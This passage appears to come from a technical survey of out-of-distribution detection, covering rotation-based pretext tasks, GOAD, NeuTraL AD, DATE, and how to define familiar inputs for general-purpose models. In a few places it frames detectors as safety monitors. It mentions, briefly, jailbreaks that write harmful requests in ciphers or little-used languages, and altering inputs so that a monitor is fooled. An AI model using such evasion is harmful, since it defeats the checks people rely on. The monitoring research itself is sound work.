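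### Adding rotation to a classifier

*Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2019) extends rotation prediction to classifiers with several familiar classes. In the paper, a CIFAR-10 classifier has a second output layer, or head, that predicts the rotation. The two heads share the rest of the network, and training minimises the sum of their losses. The paper uses a zebra to explain why this might help. Stripes may be enough to recognise a zebra, but they do not show whether it is upside down, so the rotation head has to use the animal's shape.

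The detector then combines evidence from both heads. From the class head, it takes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the uniform distribution $U$, which gives all $k$ classes the same probability, and the classifier's prediction:

$$\text{KL}[U \,\|\, p(y\mid x)] = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{c=1}^{k}\log p(c \mid x) - \log k$$

This is zero when the classifier spreads its probability evenly and grows as the classifier becomes more confident. *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021) states the usual expectation that it will be larger for ID images, since the classifier tends to concentrate its probability on their true class.

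The 2019 paper prints the OOD score as this divergence *plus* the rotation loss. But a familiar image should have a large divergence and a small rotation loss, so the two terms work against each other. The paper also defines the AUROC so that OOD images should get higher scores, which means that the divergence presumably needs a minus sign:

$$S(x) = S_{\text{rot}}(x) - \text{KL}[U \,\|\, p(y\mid x)]$$

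The sign of the divergence makes a large difference. The two three-class predictions from the first section, with top probabilities of 0.94 and 0.51, have divergences of 1.30 and 0.08. If the first belongs to a familiar image with a rotation loss of 0.05, and the second to an unfamiliar image with a rotation loss of 1.39, adding the terms gives 1.35 and 1.47, which are hard to tell apart. Subtracting the divergence from the rotation loss gives −1.25 and 1.31. The paper's formula for the one-class version sums the probabilities of the correct transformations, so it also needs a minus sign for higher scores to mean less familiar images.

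Hendrycks and colleagues compared this detector with the softmax score of an ordinary classifier on eight OOD datasets. The table shows results for five of them and the average over all eight. The false alarm rate is the share of CIFAR-10 images flagged at the threshold that catches 95% of the OOD images.

| OOD images | AUROC, softmax | AUROC, rotation | False alarms, softmax | False alarms, rotation |
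|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 91.9% | 98.9% | 25.7% | 2.7% |
| Textures | 87.9% | 97.4% | 45.4% | 8.9% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 88.5% | 93.2% | 39.5% | 28.7% |
| Places365 (scenes) | 87.7% | 92.2% | 46.0% | 38.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 87.2% | 90.9% | 45.9% | 44.9% |
| Average of all eight | 91.4% | 96.2% | 28.7% | 16.0% |

These were strong results in 2019, and the method needed no outliers to train on. But the gains were uneven, as they were with outlier exposure. Close-up textures often have no right way up, which is probably why the rotation head did badly on them and the detector flagged them. Many of the objects in CIFAR-100 stand on legs or wheels, like those in CIFAR-10. A network trained to detect a horse's rotation from the position of its legs may do just as well on a camel, which would explain why false alarms hardly fell on CIFAR-100.

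The rotation task seems to help even when the detector doesn't use the rotation head. In *Detecting semantic anomalies* (2019), the researchers left one CIFAR-10 class out of training at a time and tried to detect it with scores based on the ordinary class probabilities. Training with a rotation head improved detection, so part of the benefit probably comes from better features rather than the rotation score.

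Rotation training also raised the classifier's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, fog and similar damage from 72.3% to 76.9%, without lowering its accuracy on clean images. By contrast, outlier exposure made a classifier worse at recognising altered pictures of familiar objects in Li and colleagues' test.

### The one-class results

Hendrycks and colleagues also improved the one-class method. They combined four rotations with vertical and horizontal shifts of 8 pixels, making 36 versions of each image, and used separate heads to predict the rotation, the vertical shift and the horizontal shift. On CIFAR-10, this method averaged 90.1% AUROC, compared with 87.3% for a detector trained with outlier exposure, even though that detector had seen examples of unfamiliar images. Combining the two methods gave 95.6%. Outlier exposure alone did better than the rotation and shift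 method when the familiar class was aeroplanes, by 87.6% to 77.5%. Photographs show planes climbing, banking or seen from below, which may make their orientation harder to learn, but the paper does not test this.

The largest difference was on ImageNet. With 30 classes, each treated as familiar in turn, the full method scored 85.7% and outlier exposure 56.1%. Rotation prediction alone scored 65.3%, which accounts for less than a third of the gap. Predicting shifts as well raised this to 77.9%. Adding self-attention, which helps a network compare distant parts of an image, raised the rotation-only score to 81.6%. The comparison is therefore partly between network designs, and it does not show that rotation prediction is much better than outlier exposure in general.

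### What the method assumes

A reviewer at NeurIPS 2019, which published the paper, asked whether any auxiliary task would work just as well: "What is special about rotations?" The answer depends on the images.

Rotation prediction works only if familiar images have a usual way up. A plain ball that fills the frame looks the same at every angle, so the network receives four identical images and has to give the same four probabilities each time. The best it can do is to give each angle 0.25, for a score of 1.39. Training on more balls cannot lower this score. A plain black image cannot score below 1.39 either, which is useful if black images are unfamiliar. One of the detectors that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested accepted every plain black image.

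Golan and El-Yaniv demonstrated the problem with handwritten digits. They trained a network to distinguish eights from their mirror images. An eight looks much the same in a mirror, so the network had little to learn, and its AUROC for detecting threes was only 64.6%. When they trained on threes instead and tested how well the network detected eights, the AUROC was 95.7%. Training on eights with a 7-pixel shift in place of the mirror image raised the AUROC for detecting threes to 91.9%.

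A designer can check for this problem without any OOD data. If the network cannot identify the transformation on familiar images that it did not see in training, the designer should choose a different transformation.

The network also has to solve the task by looking at the object. If every familiar photograph has blue sky at the top, the network can infer the rotation angle from the sky and ignore the object. It would then do equally well on an unfamiliar object under the same sky, so the detector would miss that object. Good performance on familiar images does not rule out this shortcut, because the shortcut works on them.

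Finally, the method depends on the network doing badly on unfamiliar images, which becomes less likely as the familiar data become more varied. Golan and El-Yaniv saw signs of this problem when they used each of the 20 broad categories of CIFAR-100 as the familiar class. The average AUROC was 78.7%, but it was only 59.1% for household electrical devices and 58.0% for invertebrates other than insects. They attribute the difficulty to the diversity within such categories. A network trained on photographs of almost everything might generalise well enough to orient objects it had never seen, and the detector could then no longer use its errors to identify unfamiliar images.

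Some evidence links poor rotation prediction to poor classification. *What Does Rotation Prediction Tell Us about Classifier Accuracy* (2021) found a correlation above 0.90 between a network's accuracy at the two tasks across test sets based on Tiny ImageNet. Rotation accuracy could therefore help an operator estimate how well a classifier is doing on a new collection of images. The result is weaker support for stopping a system over a single image, because the correlation is between averages over whole test sets.

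### Matching the transformation to the anomaly

Even if the network learns the task well, the transformation may be unrelated to what makes an input unusual. It is still easy to tell how an image of scratched wood has been rotated, so a rotation score may not reveal the scratch.

Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2023), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, studied this problem using three kinds of detector and 420 tasks. One detector predicts transformations, as described above. Another learns to restore an original image from an altered copy, and its reconstruction error is the score. The third learns features that put familiar images close to a central point and altered copies far from it. In 60 of the tasks, the researchers made the anomalies by altering familiar images, so they knew exactly how the two differed. In the other 360, the anomalies were images from unfamiliar classes.

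In tests, detectors succeeded when the alterations used in training resembled the real anomalies. When the anomalies were flipped images, a detector trained with flips had an AUROC of 98%, but one trained on images with a missing patch had 67%. In other tests, a poor choice of alteration made the detector worse than one trained without altered images.

An improvement on average can also hide new failures. When aeroplanes were the familiar class, training with rotated aeroplanes made one detector better overall and better at catching birds, frogs and deer, but worse at catching cars and trucks, which the version without rotations had caught fairly easily. This is a serious drawback for a safety monitor, because a developer who adds a pretext task to catch more unusual inputs could miss some of the obvious ones without noticing.

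Yoo and colleagues argue that much of the apparent progress in this area comes from cherry-picking. Researchers often choose different transformations for different datasets, although someone designing a real detector would not know what the anomalies look like. Yoo and colleagues make the same criticism of outlier exposure, where researchers choose a different set of outliers to suit each test. Geometric transformations may have looked effective partly because the standard tests measure how well detectors find new kinds of object. Golan and El-Yaniv also tried blurring, sharpening and changing brightness, but dropped these transformations because they made the results worse. The transformations might have ranked differently on a test full of blurred images.

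Choosing a transformation to suit the anomalies is reasonable when the designer knows something about them. CutPaste, a 2021 method for finding defects in manufactured objects, cuts a patch out of a normal image, pastes it elsewhere in the same image, and trains a network to detect the change. The pasted patch is a small local flaw, like a crack or a stain. On industrial defects, CutPaste's average AUROC was 90.9%, compared with 73.1% for rotation. A factory can use this approach because it knows that defects are usually small and local, but someone monitoring for unforeseen failures does not have that kind of knowledge.

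A later method, ST-SSAD, tries to tune the alteration without labels. It compares altered training images with the unlabelled images in the test set, and adjusts the alteration to make the two groups more alike. In tests on 41 tasks, covering both industrial defects and unfamiliar classes, tuning improved detection. The method suits a factory that has already collected a batch of products, some of them defective. It is less useful for monitoring rare failures, because the inputs collected so far may not include any.

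### What image detectors use now

Recent work on images relies mainly on scores from a trained classifier. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025) describes scores based on a model's outputs, scores based on its internal features (such as the Mahalanobis distance), and methods that change how the model is trained, often by adding real or artificial outliers. *RankOOD* compares its own score with several based on outputs, including the softmax score from 2016, the largest logit, and the energy score, $-\log \sum_c e^{z_c}$, which is lower when the logits are large.

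Some of the newer tests would also be difficult for a rotation detector. *Image-based Outlier Synthesis* (2026) includes a test in which only some classes of car are familiar. All cars have their wheels at the bottom, so a network that can orient the familiar ones should usually orient the others correctly too. The paper uses scores based on a classifier's outputs, including a version of ODIN, which divides the logits by a constant before applying softmax.

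Scores of this kind usually need only one pass through the network, and a developer can often add them to a trained model without retraining it. They also do not require an input with a right way up, so it is easier to see how they might apply to a sentence or a row of a table.

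## What can replace image transformations in text, time series and tables?

The rotation method gives a network a pretext task that it learns to do well on familiar data and does badly on other data. This approach is general, but rotation is specific to photographs, which usually have a right way up. A table row has no right way up, and its columns could come in any order without changing what the row means. Researchers therefore need a different task for data other than images.

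### Random transformations for tables

Bergman and Hoshen (2020), in *Classification-Based Anomaly Detection for General Data*, replace rotations with random affine transformations. They treat each row as a vector $x$ of numbers and define the $m$-th transformation as

$$T(x,m) = W_m x + b_m$$

where $W_m$ is a matrix of random numbers and $b_m$ is a shift, which they set to zero in their experiments on tables. Each transformed row is a set of random weighted sums of the original columns. The network has to work out which matrix produced it. Rotating or flipping an image is a special case in which the matrix only moves pixels around.

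A small example shows why this can work. Suppose a table has two columns, and every training row has the same positive number in both, such as (3, 3) or (5, 5). One transformation leaves the row unchanged, and the other reverses the sign of the second number. The network can learn that equal numbers indicate the first transformation and opposite numbers indicate the second. Now take the row (4, −4). The first transformation leaves it as (4, −4), so the network predicts the second. The second turns it into (4, 4), so the network predicts the first. Because both predictions are wrong, the row gets a high OOD score.

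The row (1000, 1000) is also unusual, but its numbers are equal, so the network may name both transformations correctly. Bergman and Hoshen's method, GOAD, has a safeguard against this. It learns features $f$ in which the rows produced by each transformation cluster around a centre $c_m$, and it computes probabilities from the distances to the centres:

$$P(m \mid T(x,m)) = \frac{e^{-\|f(T(x,m))-c_m\|^2}+\epsilon}{\sum_{m'} e^{-\|f(T(x,m))-c_{m'}\|^2}+M\epsilon}$$

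Here $M$ is the number of transformations and $\epsilon$ is a small constant. The score is the sum of $-\log P(m \mid T(x,m))$ over all the transformations. When the features are far from every centre, the exponentials almost vanish and each transformation gets a probability of about $1/M$, which is chance level. If the features of (1000, 1000) are that far out, the row gets a high score too.

Bergman and Hoshen tested GOAD on two medical tables and two large tables of computer network connections. They flagged exactly as many rows as there were anomalies, so their accuracy measure, the F1 score, equals recall, the share of anomalies caught. GOAD caught 52.0% of the anomalies in a table of heart-rhythm patients and 74.5% in a thyroid table, while a group of autoencoders, which are networks that compress an input and try to rebuild it, caught 51.5% and 75.0%. GOAD was clearly better only on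 the network tables, where it caught 98.4% and 98.9% and the autoencoders caught 92.7% and 95.9%. In one of the network tables, most connections are attacks, so the benchmark treats attacks as familiar and ordinary traffic as anomalous.

The distance-based probabilities may not matter much, since *Self-supervise, Refine, Repeat* (2021) reports similar results with an ordinary classifier. Random matrices were not competitive on images because they scramble the pixel order that image networks rely on.

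Random transformations make a detector harder to fool. In a test on images, Bergman and Hoshen altered anomalies so that one detector could more easily identify which transformation had been applied to them. Its accuracy at this task rose by 12.8% on the altered anomalies, but the accuracy of a detector with a different random set of transformations rose by only 3%. The operator of a monitor could therefore make it harder to fool by keeping the transformations secret.

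### Learned transformations

*Neural Transformation Learning for Deep Anomaly Detection Beyond Images* (Qiu, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2021) introduces NeuTraL AD, a detector that learns its own transformations. It trains $K$ small networks $T_1,\dots,T_K$ that each transform the input, along with an encoder $f$ that turns the results into feature vectors.

Plain transformation prediction fails in this setting because the networks can ignore the input. The first can replace every input with the number 1, the second with the number 2, and so on. Identifying the transformation is then trivial, and the loss approaches zero. Because the outputs contain no information about the input, unfamiliar inputs get the same low loss as familiar ones. Qiu and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 1.

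Proposition 2 concerns a common form of *contrastive learning*, in which a network has to match two altered versions of the same input among versions of other inputs. The networks that alter the inputs can meet this objective without learning any useful alterations. They can leave every input unchanged, since identical copies are easy to match.

To prevent this, Qiu and colleagues set two requirements. The semantics requirement is that a transformed input must keep relevant information from the original. The diversity requirement is that the transformations must produce different results. Their loss rewards both. Let $z=f(x)$ be the features of the original input, let $z_k=f(T_k(x))$ be those of its $k$-th transformed version, and let $h(a,b)=\exp(\text{sim}(a,b)/\tau)$. The similarity $\text{sim}$ is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and −1 for opposite vectors, and $\tau$ is a constant.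 The score is

$$S(x) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log\frac{h(z_k,z)}{h(z_k,z)+\sum_{l\neq k}h(z_k,z_l)}$$

Each fraction is large when a transformed version resembles the original and differs from the other versions. Training minimises the average of $S$ over the familiar data, and $S$ is then the OOD score. $S$ can be computed from one input at a time, which is convenient for a monitor.

If two transformations both copy the input, each fraction is 1/2 and the score is 1.39. Qiu and colleagues found an arrangement with a lower score, in which $z_1$ and $z_2$ point in opposite directions and both are at right angles to $z$. With $\tau=1$, its score is 0.63. They state in Proposition 3 that neither copying nor the constant outputs of Proposition 1 minimises the new loss.

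This guarantee is fairly narrow because it rules out only one set of constant outputs. The loss compares versions of a single input, so a flexible enough network could in principle assign the same well-arranged vectors to every input and learn nothing about the data. The transformation networks in the experiments had no bias terms (constants added to a layer's output), which probably makes this harder. In practice, training separated the scores of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

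The table below gives AUROCs for whole time series, such as the recorded movements of a person's wrist. The local outlier factor (LOF), an older method, flags an input if the data around it are much sparser than the data around its neighbours. The hand-made transformations reverse a series in time, flip the order of its channels, or shift it by a quarter of its length. One class at a time is familiar in the first four columns of results, and all classes but one are familiar in the last two.

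| Data | LOF | Random (GOAD) | Hand-made | Learned | LOF, varied data | Learned, varied data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 98.3% | 94.7% | 96.7% | 98.9% | 93.1% | 85.1% |
| Aircraft-control gestures | 89.2% | 87.1% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 71.2% | 74.8% |
| Pen movements | 97.8% | 97.7% | 97.9% | 99.3% | 90.3% | 87.4% |
| Epilepsy | 56.1% | 76.7% | 80.4% | 92.6% | 54.7% | 80.5% |
| Racket sports | 57.4% | 79.9% | 87.7% | 86.5% | 59.4% | 80.0% |

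Learned transformations did best on four of the five datasets when one class was familiar. Qiu and colleagues highlight the epilepsy dataset, where they say they raised the best AUROC from 82.6% to 92.6%, but their own results include another method at 85.8%, so the lead was closer to 7 points than 10. The dataset is also less medical than its name suggests, because its 275 recordings are of healthy people walking, running, sawing and imitating a seizure.

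They also used a tenth of the test set to choose how each transformation combines with the data. Someone facing unknown anomalies could not do this, although GOAD had a similar advantage in the comparison.

The last two columns are more worrying for general models, because the learned method got worse on every dataset when the familiar data became more varied. LOF overtook it on two of the datasets. Rotation prediction had the same weakness with broad categories of images.

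NeuTraL AD beat GOAD on all four of Bergman and Hoshen's tables, using 11 transformations where GOAD had used 64 or 256. Its largest gain over GOAD was on the heart-rhythm table, where it caught 60.3% of the anomalies. Isolation forest, a 2008 method without a neural network, came second on that table with 57.4%.

*NeuCoReClass AD* (Sánchez-Ferrera, Mori and colleagues, 2025) simultaneously trains a time-series detector to identify learned transformations, reconstruct the original series and perform a contrastive task. It also requires transformed series to look like corrupted versions of normal ones.

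Sánchez-Ferrera, Wetzer and colleagues (2026) allow either learned or hand-made transformations in *ProtoX-AD*. They note that engineers looking for water leaks have scaled up normal flow readings, because a leak looks like increased consumption. Their detector learns to tell such altered series from unaltered ones. It then scores each new series without altering it, and the score is high if the series looks scaled up. Like the pasted patches in CutPaste, the altered series imitate an expected fault, so the method offers less protection against unexpected faults.

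### Replacing words

In *DATE*, Manolache, Brad and Burceanu (2021) adapt the idea to text by replacing words. For news articles, they fix 50 patterns in advance, each marking half of the positions in a text. During training, they pick a pattern and replace the tokens at the marked positions. In their example, "bank hikes prices before election" becomes "bank hikes fees before referendum". The network must predict which tokens are replacements and which of the 50 patterns was used. Predicting the pattern corresponds to predicting which rotation was applied to an image.

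At test time, DATE gives the network the unaltered text. The network estimates the probability that each token is original, and a low average marks the text as unfamiliar. A network trained on sports reports, for example, should give "parliament" a lower probability than "goalkeeper". This takes one pass through the network instead of one per transformation, and the token probabilities show a human reviewer which words made the text look unfamiliar.

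Manolache and colleagues tested their method by treating each topic in a collection as familiar in turn. On AG News, which has four topics, its average AUROC was 90.0%, compared with 84.0% for a one-class support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary around the familiar data. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of internet discussion posts, its average was 83.2%, compared with 71.6% for the support vector machine. Its results there ranged from 69.7% when science posts were familiar to 92.1% when computing posts were.

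The pattern task added little accuracy. Predicting the replaced tokens alone gave 89.4% on AG News, and predicting the pattern alone gave 85.9%. Combining the tasks mainly made training more stable. With the token task alone, the AUROC could peak early in training and then fall steeply, which a developer without labelled anomalies could not detect.

Manolache and colleagues trained DATE from scratch because they worried that a pretrained network would already have learned about the outliers and would treat them as normal. Mai, Davies and Griffin (2022), in *Self-Supervised Losses for One-Class Textual Anomaly Detection*, instead started from BERT, a pretrained language model, and trained it further on familiar text with one of three tasks: filling in hidden words, predicting the next word, or matching two slightly different encodings of the same sentence (a contrastive task). They used the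 loss on a new text as its OOD score.

These detectors did better overall than earlier methods, including DATE, especially when the familiar text covered several classes. Pretraining therefore seems to have helped more than it hurt, at least for a model like BERT that was further trained on the reference data.

The best task depended on the type of anomaly. Mai and colleagues tested texts from unfamiliar classes and familiar sentences with their words shuffled. Next-word prediction detected shuffled sentences best. When they shuffled blocks of four words instead of single words, which is harder to notice, its AUROC fell by only 4%, compared with 11% for filling in hidden words. The contrastive task did poorly on shuffled text, which they attribute to its loss depending on the sentence as a whole. They removed punctuation and common words from all the texts, so the figures may not carry over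 to ordinary prose.

Another approach skips the pretext task and applies a simple detector to feature vectors from a large language model. *Text-ADBench* (2025) found that simple detectors using these features can match or beat more complex neural detectors. In *TAD-Bench* (2025), this kind of detector did well on spam, had mixed results on fake news and did poorly on offensive language, where the signs are often implicit and depend on context. Offensive language is probably closer than spam to what a safety monitor has to catch.

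Detectors for audio and code also tend to build on a model trained for another purpose. *AP-OOD* (2026) applies a method developed for text to recordings of 15 machines. It trains a network to tell seven of the machines apart and treats the other eight as OOD. The labels take almost no effort to collect, since whoever records a machine knows which one it is. For code, *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses models pretrained on programs and their comments. It points out that the comment, the code or both may be unfamiliar, so a detector that examines only one could miss a shift in the other.

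### Doubts about pretext tasks for tables

Mai, Davies and Griffin, who also compared the text losses, later found much less benefit for tables. In *Understanding the limitations of self-supervised learning for tabular anomaly detection* (2023), they trained networks on 26 tables with a range of pretext tasks, such as identifying how the data had been rotated, identifying how the columns had been shuffled and rebuilding altered rows. They measured the distance from each new row's features to those of the nearest familiar rows. No pretext task beat the same nearest-neighbour method on the raw columns, even with the best combination of network and loss reported for each task.

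One of the tables, which describes more than 500,000 network connections in three columns, shows what went wrong. Of these connections, 2,211 are attacks. On the raw data, the detectors tested had a median AUROC of 99.7%. With features from the rotation task, the nearest-neighbour method fell to 71.8%, while isolation forest stayed at about 99%. A classifier trained with labels could also find the attacks, so the features had kept the necessary information. But the network had turned three columns into well over a hundred features, most of them irrelevant, and these outweighed the relevant ones when the nearest-neighbour method measured distances. Discarding the directions in which familiar data varied most recovered much of the lost performance. Li, Lu and colleagues found a similar problem with irrelevant features in image classifiers.

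This tested the features, but GOAD normally uses its own transformation score. Mai and colleagues cite an earlier study that ran GOAD in full and also found that the nearest-neighbour method on raw data performed better.

Pretext tasks did help with some artificial anomalies. Identifying rotations or altered columns worked better than using the raw data when anomalies broke the usual relationship between columns, as (4, −4) does in the example above. Contrastive tasks worked better for anomalies close to the familiar data. No task helped with anomalies scattered across the whole range of values, and the tasks' ranking on these anomalies was the most similar to their ranking on the real tables. The negative result may therefore be partly due to the kinds of anomaly in the benchmark.

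Newer work has not settled which methods work best for tables. *How Far Can Untrained Neural Networks Go in Anomaly Detection?* (2026) still lists nearest neighbours and isolation forest among the competitive methods. But it also reports that most of the best recent methods train a neural network for each task, and that leading ones increasingly model how familiar rows respond to noise or other changes. These leading methods use a looser form of the idea behind rotation prediction.

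Some researchers now use pretrained models for tables as well. *Tabular Foundation Models are Strong Graph Anomaly Detectors* (2026) describes models that learn from a vast collection of artificial tables and can then make predictions about a new table from example rows, without further training. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that such models generally beat older methods when some anomalies have labels, and that their lead grew with the number of labels. This makes them useful for known faults, but detection is harder without labels. For that case, *TaskBridge* (2026) lists five existing detectors based on pretrained table models.

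### Choosing settings without labels

Even a good pretext task has settings that someone has to choose. Li, Wang and van Leeuwen (2025), in *Towards Automated Self-Supervised Learning for Truly Unsupervised Graph Anomaly Detection*, examined this problem for graphs, which are sets of linked items such as accounts joined by payments. Many of the methods they reviewed are presented as needing no labels, but their developers used the labels of the test anomalies to pick the settings. One method combines two losses, and its developers chose a weight of 0.8 for two datasets and 0.6 for a third by checking which gave the best results. Yoo and colleagues made the same complaint about image transformations.

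Li, Wang and van Leeuwen ran ten methods with many settings. On average, the most stable method's worst AUROC was 7.3% lower than its best, and the least stable method's was 30.0% lower. On one dataset, the gap reached 72.6%. A published result that depends on the best setting may therefore be far above what a user would get.

Their remedy, AutoGAD, chooses settings without labels. If about $k$ of the items are anomalous, it picks the settings under which the $k$ highest scores stand out most clearly from the rest:

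$$T = \frac{\mu_{\text{top}}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2_{\text{top}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the scores in each group. On average, AutoGAD's choice beat the median setting for eight of the ten methods, by 0.6% to 5.6%. It fell short of the best setting by 1.7% to 14.1%. In the worst case, its AUROC was 46% below that of the median setting.

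The supporting proof assumes that the top group consists of real anomalies, but in practice it consists of whatever the detector ranked highest. A detector that confidently flags the wrong items can also produce a large $T$. The method also requires a rough estimate of how common anomalies are and, like ST-SSAD, requires some anomalies already in the data.

### Next-word prediction

In text, the pretext task can be predicting the next word, since each word is a label for the words before it. Developers don't have to choose a transformation or fix a set of patterns. They already train language models this way, so a model's perplexity, which measures how poorly it predicts a text on average, can serve as an OOD score without a separate detector.

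But the score depends on how predictable a text is as well as how unfamiliar it is. A model will predict a list of serial numbers poorly even if its training data were full of such lists, while a sentence repeated ten times soon becomes predictable even if its subject is new.

To work as a detector, next-word prediction also has to be harder on unfamiliar text, just as rotation prediction has to be harder on unfamiliar images. A model trained only on sports reports should be worse at predicting the words of a medical paper, but a general model's training data, drawn from much of the internet, includes plenty of both. Mai and colleagues therefore trained BERT further on a narrow collection, such as news on a single topic, which then defined what was familiar. A developer could build a monitor for a general-purpose assistant in the same way, but would first have to decide which texts to count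 as familiar.

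## What counts as out of distribution for a general-purpose model?

A question can be absent from a model's training data and still be familiar enough for the model to answer. Suppose a user explains that a "brillet" is a hollow green cube of thin glass that hums when wet, and asks what will happen if one falls on a stone floor. The training data almost certainly do not contain this question, because the object does not exist. A capable language model will still answer that the brillet will probably break, because it can combine what it has learned about glass, floors and falling.

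Nearly every text longer than a few sentences is new to a model, in the sense that the exact string is not in its training data. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ possible strings of 20 tokens, far more than any corpus could hold. A detector that flagged every unseen string would therefore flag almost everything. It has to judge a text by its source instead, but for a general model it is unclear which source to use as the reference.

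Dong, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models*, survey guardrails, which are programs that check a language model's inputs and outputs. They consider it very difficult, and perhaps impossible, to define OOD inputs for a language model in general, because the training corpus is so large that nobody can say precisely what it leaves out. They compare six guardrail tools and credit only one with handling OOD inputs. Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, add that outsiders often have no access to the training data, and that a model with many abilities has no clear task boundary to check an input against.

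Researchers who need OOD text sometimes use documents published after the model's training data end. Song and colleagues point out that such a test soon goes out of date as newer models appear. Recent text also isn't necessarily unusual, since this week's weather report reads much like last year's. Song and colleagues instead use film-review sentences rewritten in other styles, such as Shakespeare's English. But the rewritten sentences keep their meaning, so this is a covariate shift. An internet corpus also surely includes Shakespeare.

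*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes the same difficulty in tests of how well models cope with unfamiliar data. A researcher might train a model on photographs and test it on paintings, but if the model started from weights pretrained on web images, the pretraining data may have included similar paintings. Training every model from scratch avoids this problem but is very expensive. Researchers can also take new photographs, as they did for the test set ObjectNet, but future developers may collect those photographs from the web and train on them.

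### Five possible reference distributions

A general-purpose model is trained on several datasets, and its operator can add other standards for what counts as normal. The table compares five candidates for the reference distribution.

| Reference distribution | Who can use it | What an alarm means | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | The developer, or anyone if the corpus is public | The model has had little practice with such text | Harmful requests about well-documented subjects |
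| Fine-tuning data | Whoever fine-tuned the model | The input differs from the examples that adapted the model to its job | Harmful inputs that resemble those examples |
| Post-training safety data | Usually only the developer | The safety training did not cover such inputs | Inputs that the training covered without fixing the model's behaviour |
| Declared task or list of classes | Anyone who can write it down | The input is outside the intended job | Harmful or strange requests within the job |
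| Observed use | The operator of the service | Users have rarely sent such inputs before | Misuse that is already common |

Suppose an airline fine-tunes a general model on past conversations with its customers, and a customer then asks for a refund in Morse code. The web contains many explanations and examples of Morse code, so a detector based on the pretraining corpus might not flag the message. A detector based on the fine-tuning data would probably flag it, because none of the past conversations resemble it.

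If the developer's safety examples are all in ordinary sentences, a detector based on them should flag a prompt in Morse code too. This alarm is the most relevant to safety, because the model may understand Morse code without having learned to apply its safety training to it. Dong and colleagues describe attacks that exploit such gaps by writing harmful requests in ciphers or in languages with little training text.

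A detector based on the declared task would accept the Morse code message if refunds are on the airline's list of tasks, unless the airline has also declared which languages and formats it supports. A detector based on observed use would flag the first such message, but would stop flagging them if thousands of customers started sending them. The operator could still notice that Morse code had grown from nothing to 5% of all messages, but that requires comparing batches of messages, and most OOD detectors score one input at a time.

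The refund request is harmless, so an alarm would only be a reason to look more closely. The same message can also be out of distribution relative to one of the five references but not another, so a detector's results are hard to interpret unless its designer says which reference the detector uses.

Researchers can avoid some of the uncertainty by working with data they know. They can train a small model only on simple children's stories or, like Feng and colleagues, restrict a guard model's training data. A detector can also use two references at once by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a text before and after fine-tuning.

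### Checking against real training data

Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *OODBench*, tried to test the boundary against the training data of vision-language models, which process images and text together. They argue that searching for categories missing from that data cannot work, because these models have no fixed list of known categories. They instead count an object in a picture as OOD if training probably did little to connect it with that picture. This covers minor objects that have little to do with the scene and objects in an unusual form. A bottle on a shelf behind a wedding party might qualify, even though bottles are common.

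To find such cases, they used CLIP and BLIP-2, two models that score how well a picture matches a piece of text. A picture paired with the name of an object in it becomes a candidate if the pair scores below a threshold, or if the name of something else scores higher. Candidates that both models select are "hard", and those that only one selects are "simple". After people checked the candidates, the benchmark had about 40,000 yes-or-no questions about whether a picture contains a given object. The boundary depends on the threshold. In one comparison, lowering it from 0.05 to 0.005 cut the number of hard cases from 9,882 to 4,274.

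Lin and colleagues then looked for overlap between the benchmark and the models' training data. From 93 open models, they kept 50 whose developers had disclosed enough about their data and had trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labelled objects. The benchmark uses COCO's validation images, but most of the models had trained on its training images, so they applied the same selection rules to the training images. For each selected object, they searched all the text paired with its image in the models' training data, including captions and conversations. The overlap rate is the share of selected objects that this text mentions.

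For 49 of the 50 models, the overlap rate was at most 5%, even after allowing for sampling error. With a limit of 2%, only 27 models passed. From these counts, Lin and colleagues infer with 95% confidence that at least 89% of comparable models would pass the 5% limit and at least 39% would pass the 2% limit. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the calculation treats the 50 models as independent, but many are closely related, including 13 versions of InternVL2 and InternVL2.5.

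Lin and colleagues searched only the text attached to COCO images and found that it rarely mentions the selected objects. The models may still have seen such objects often. For example, a model may have learned about bottles from millions of other pictures. The search also could not rule out similar scenes elsewhere in the training data.

For closed models, they had no training data to search, so they relied on drops in accuracy instead. GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, answered 92% of the ID questions correctly and 65% of the hard OOD questions. This drop shows that the hard questions are difficult, but it doesn't show that they are OOD, because small or partly hidden objects are hard to recognise in any photograph. If researchers use poor performance to decide that an input is OOD, they cannot also use it as evidence that OOD inputs cause failures.

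### Declaring what is familiar

A designer can avoid the search through training data by declaring which inputs the system should accept. Vision-language models make this easy for images. OpenAI's CLIP learned from pictures and their captions to produce similar feature vectors for a picture and a text that describes it. A user can therefore create a classifier by writing a short description $t_c$ of each class, such as "a photo of a dog". If $f$ produces the features of a picture and $g$ those of a text, the probability of class $c$ is

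$$p(c \mid x) = \frac{\exp(\text{sim}(f(x), g(t_c))/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\text{sim}(f(x), g(t_k))/\tau)}$$

where $\text{sim}$ measures similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. One minus the largest probability can then serve as the OOD score, as with an ordinary classifier.

Suppose the user lists dogs and cats as the in-distribution classes, and $\tau$ is 0.05. A picture of a dog has similarities of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.22 to "cat", which gives a top probability of 0.83 and an OOD score of 0.17. A picture of a bicycle has similarities of 0.18 and 0.17, which gives an OOD score of 0.45. CLIP was surely trained on many pictures of bicycles, but the bicycle is OOD relative to the user's list. If the user adds bicycles to the list, they become in-distribution without retraining.

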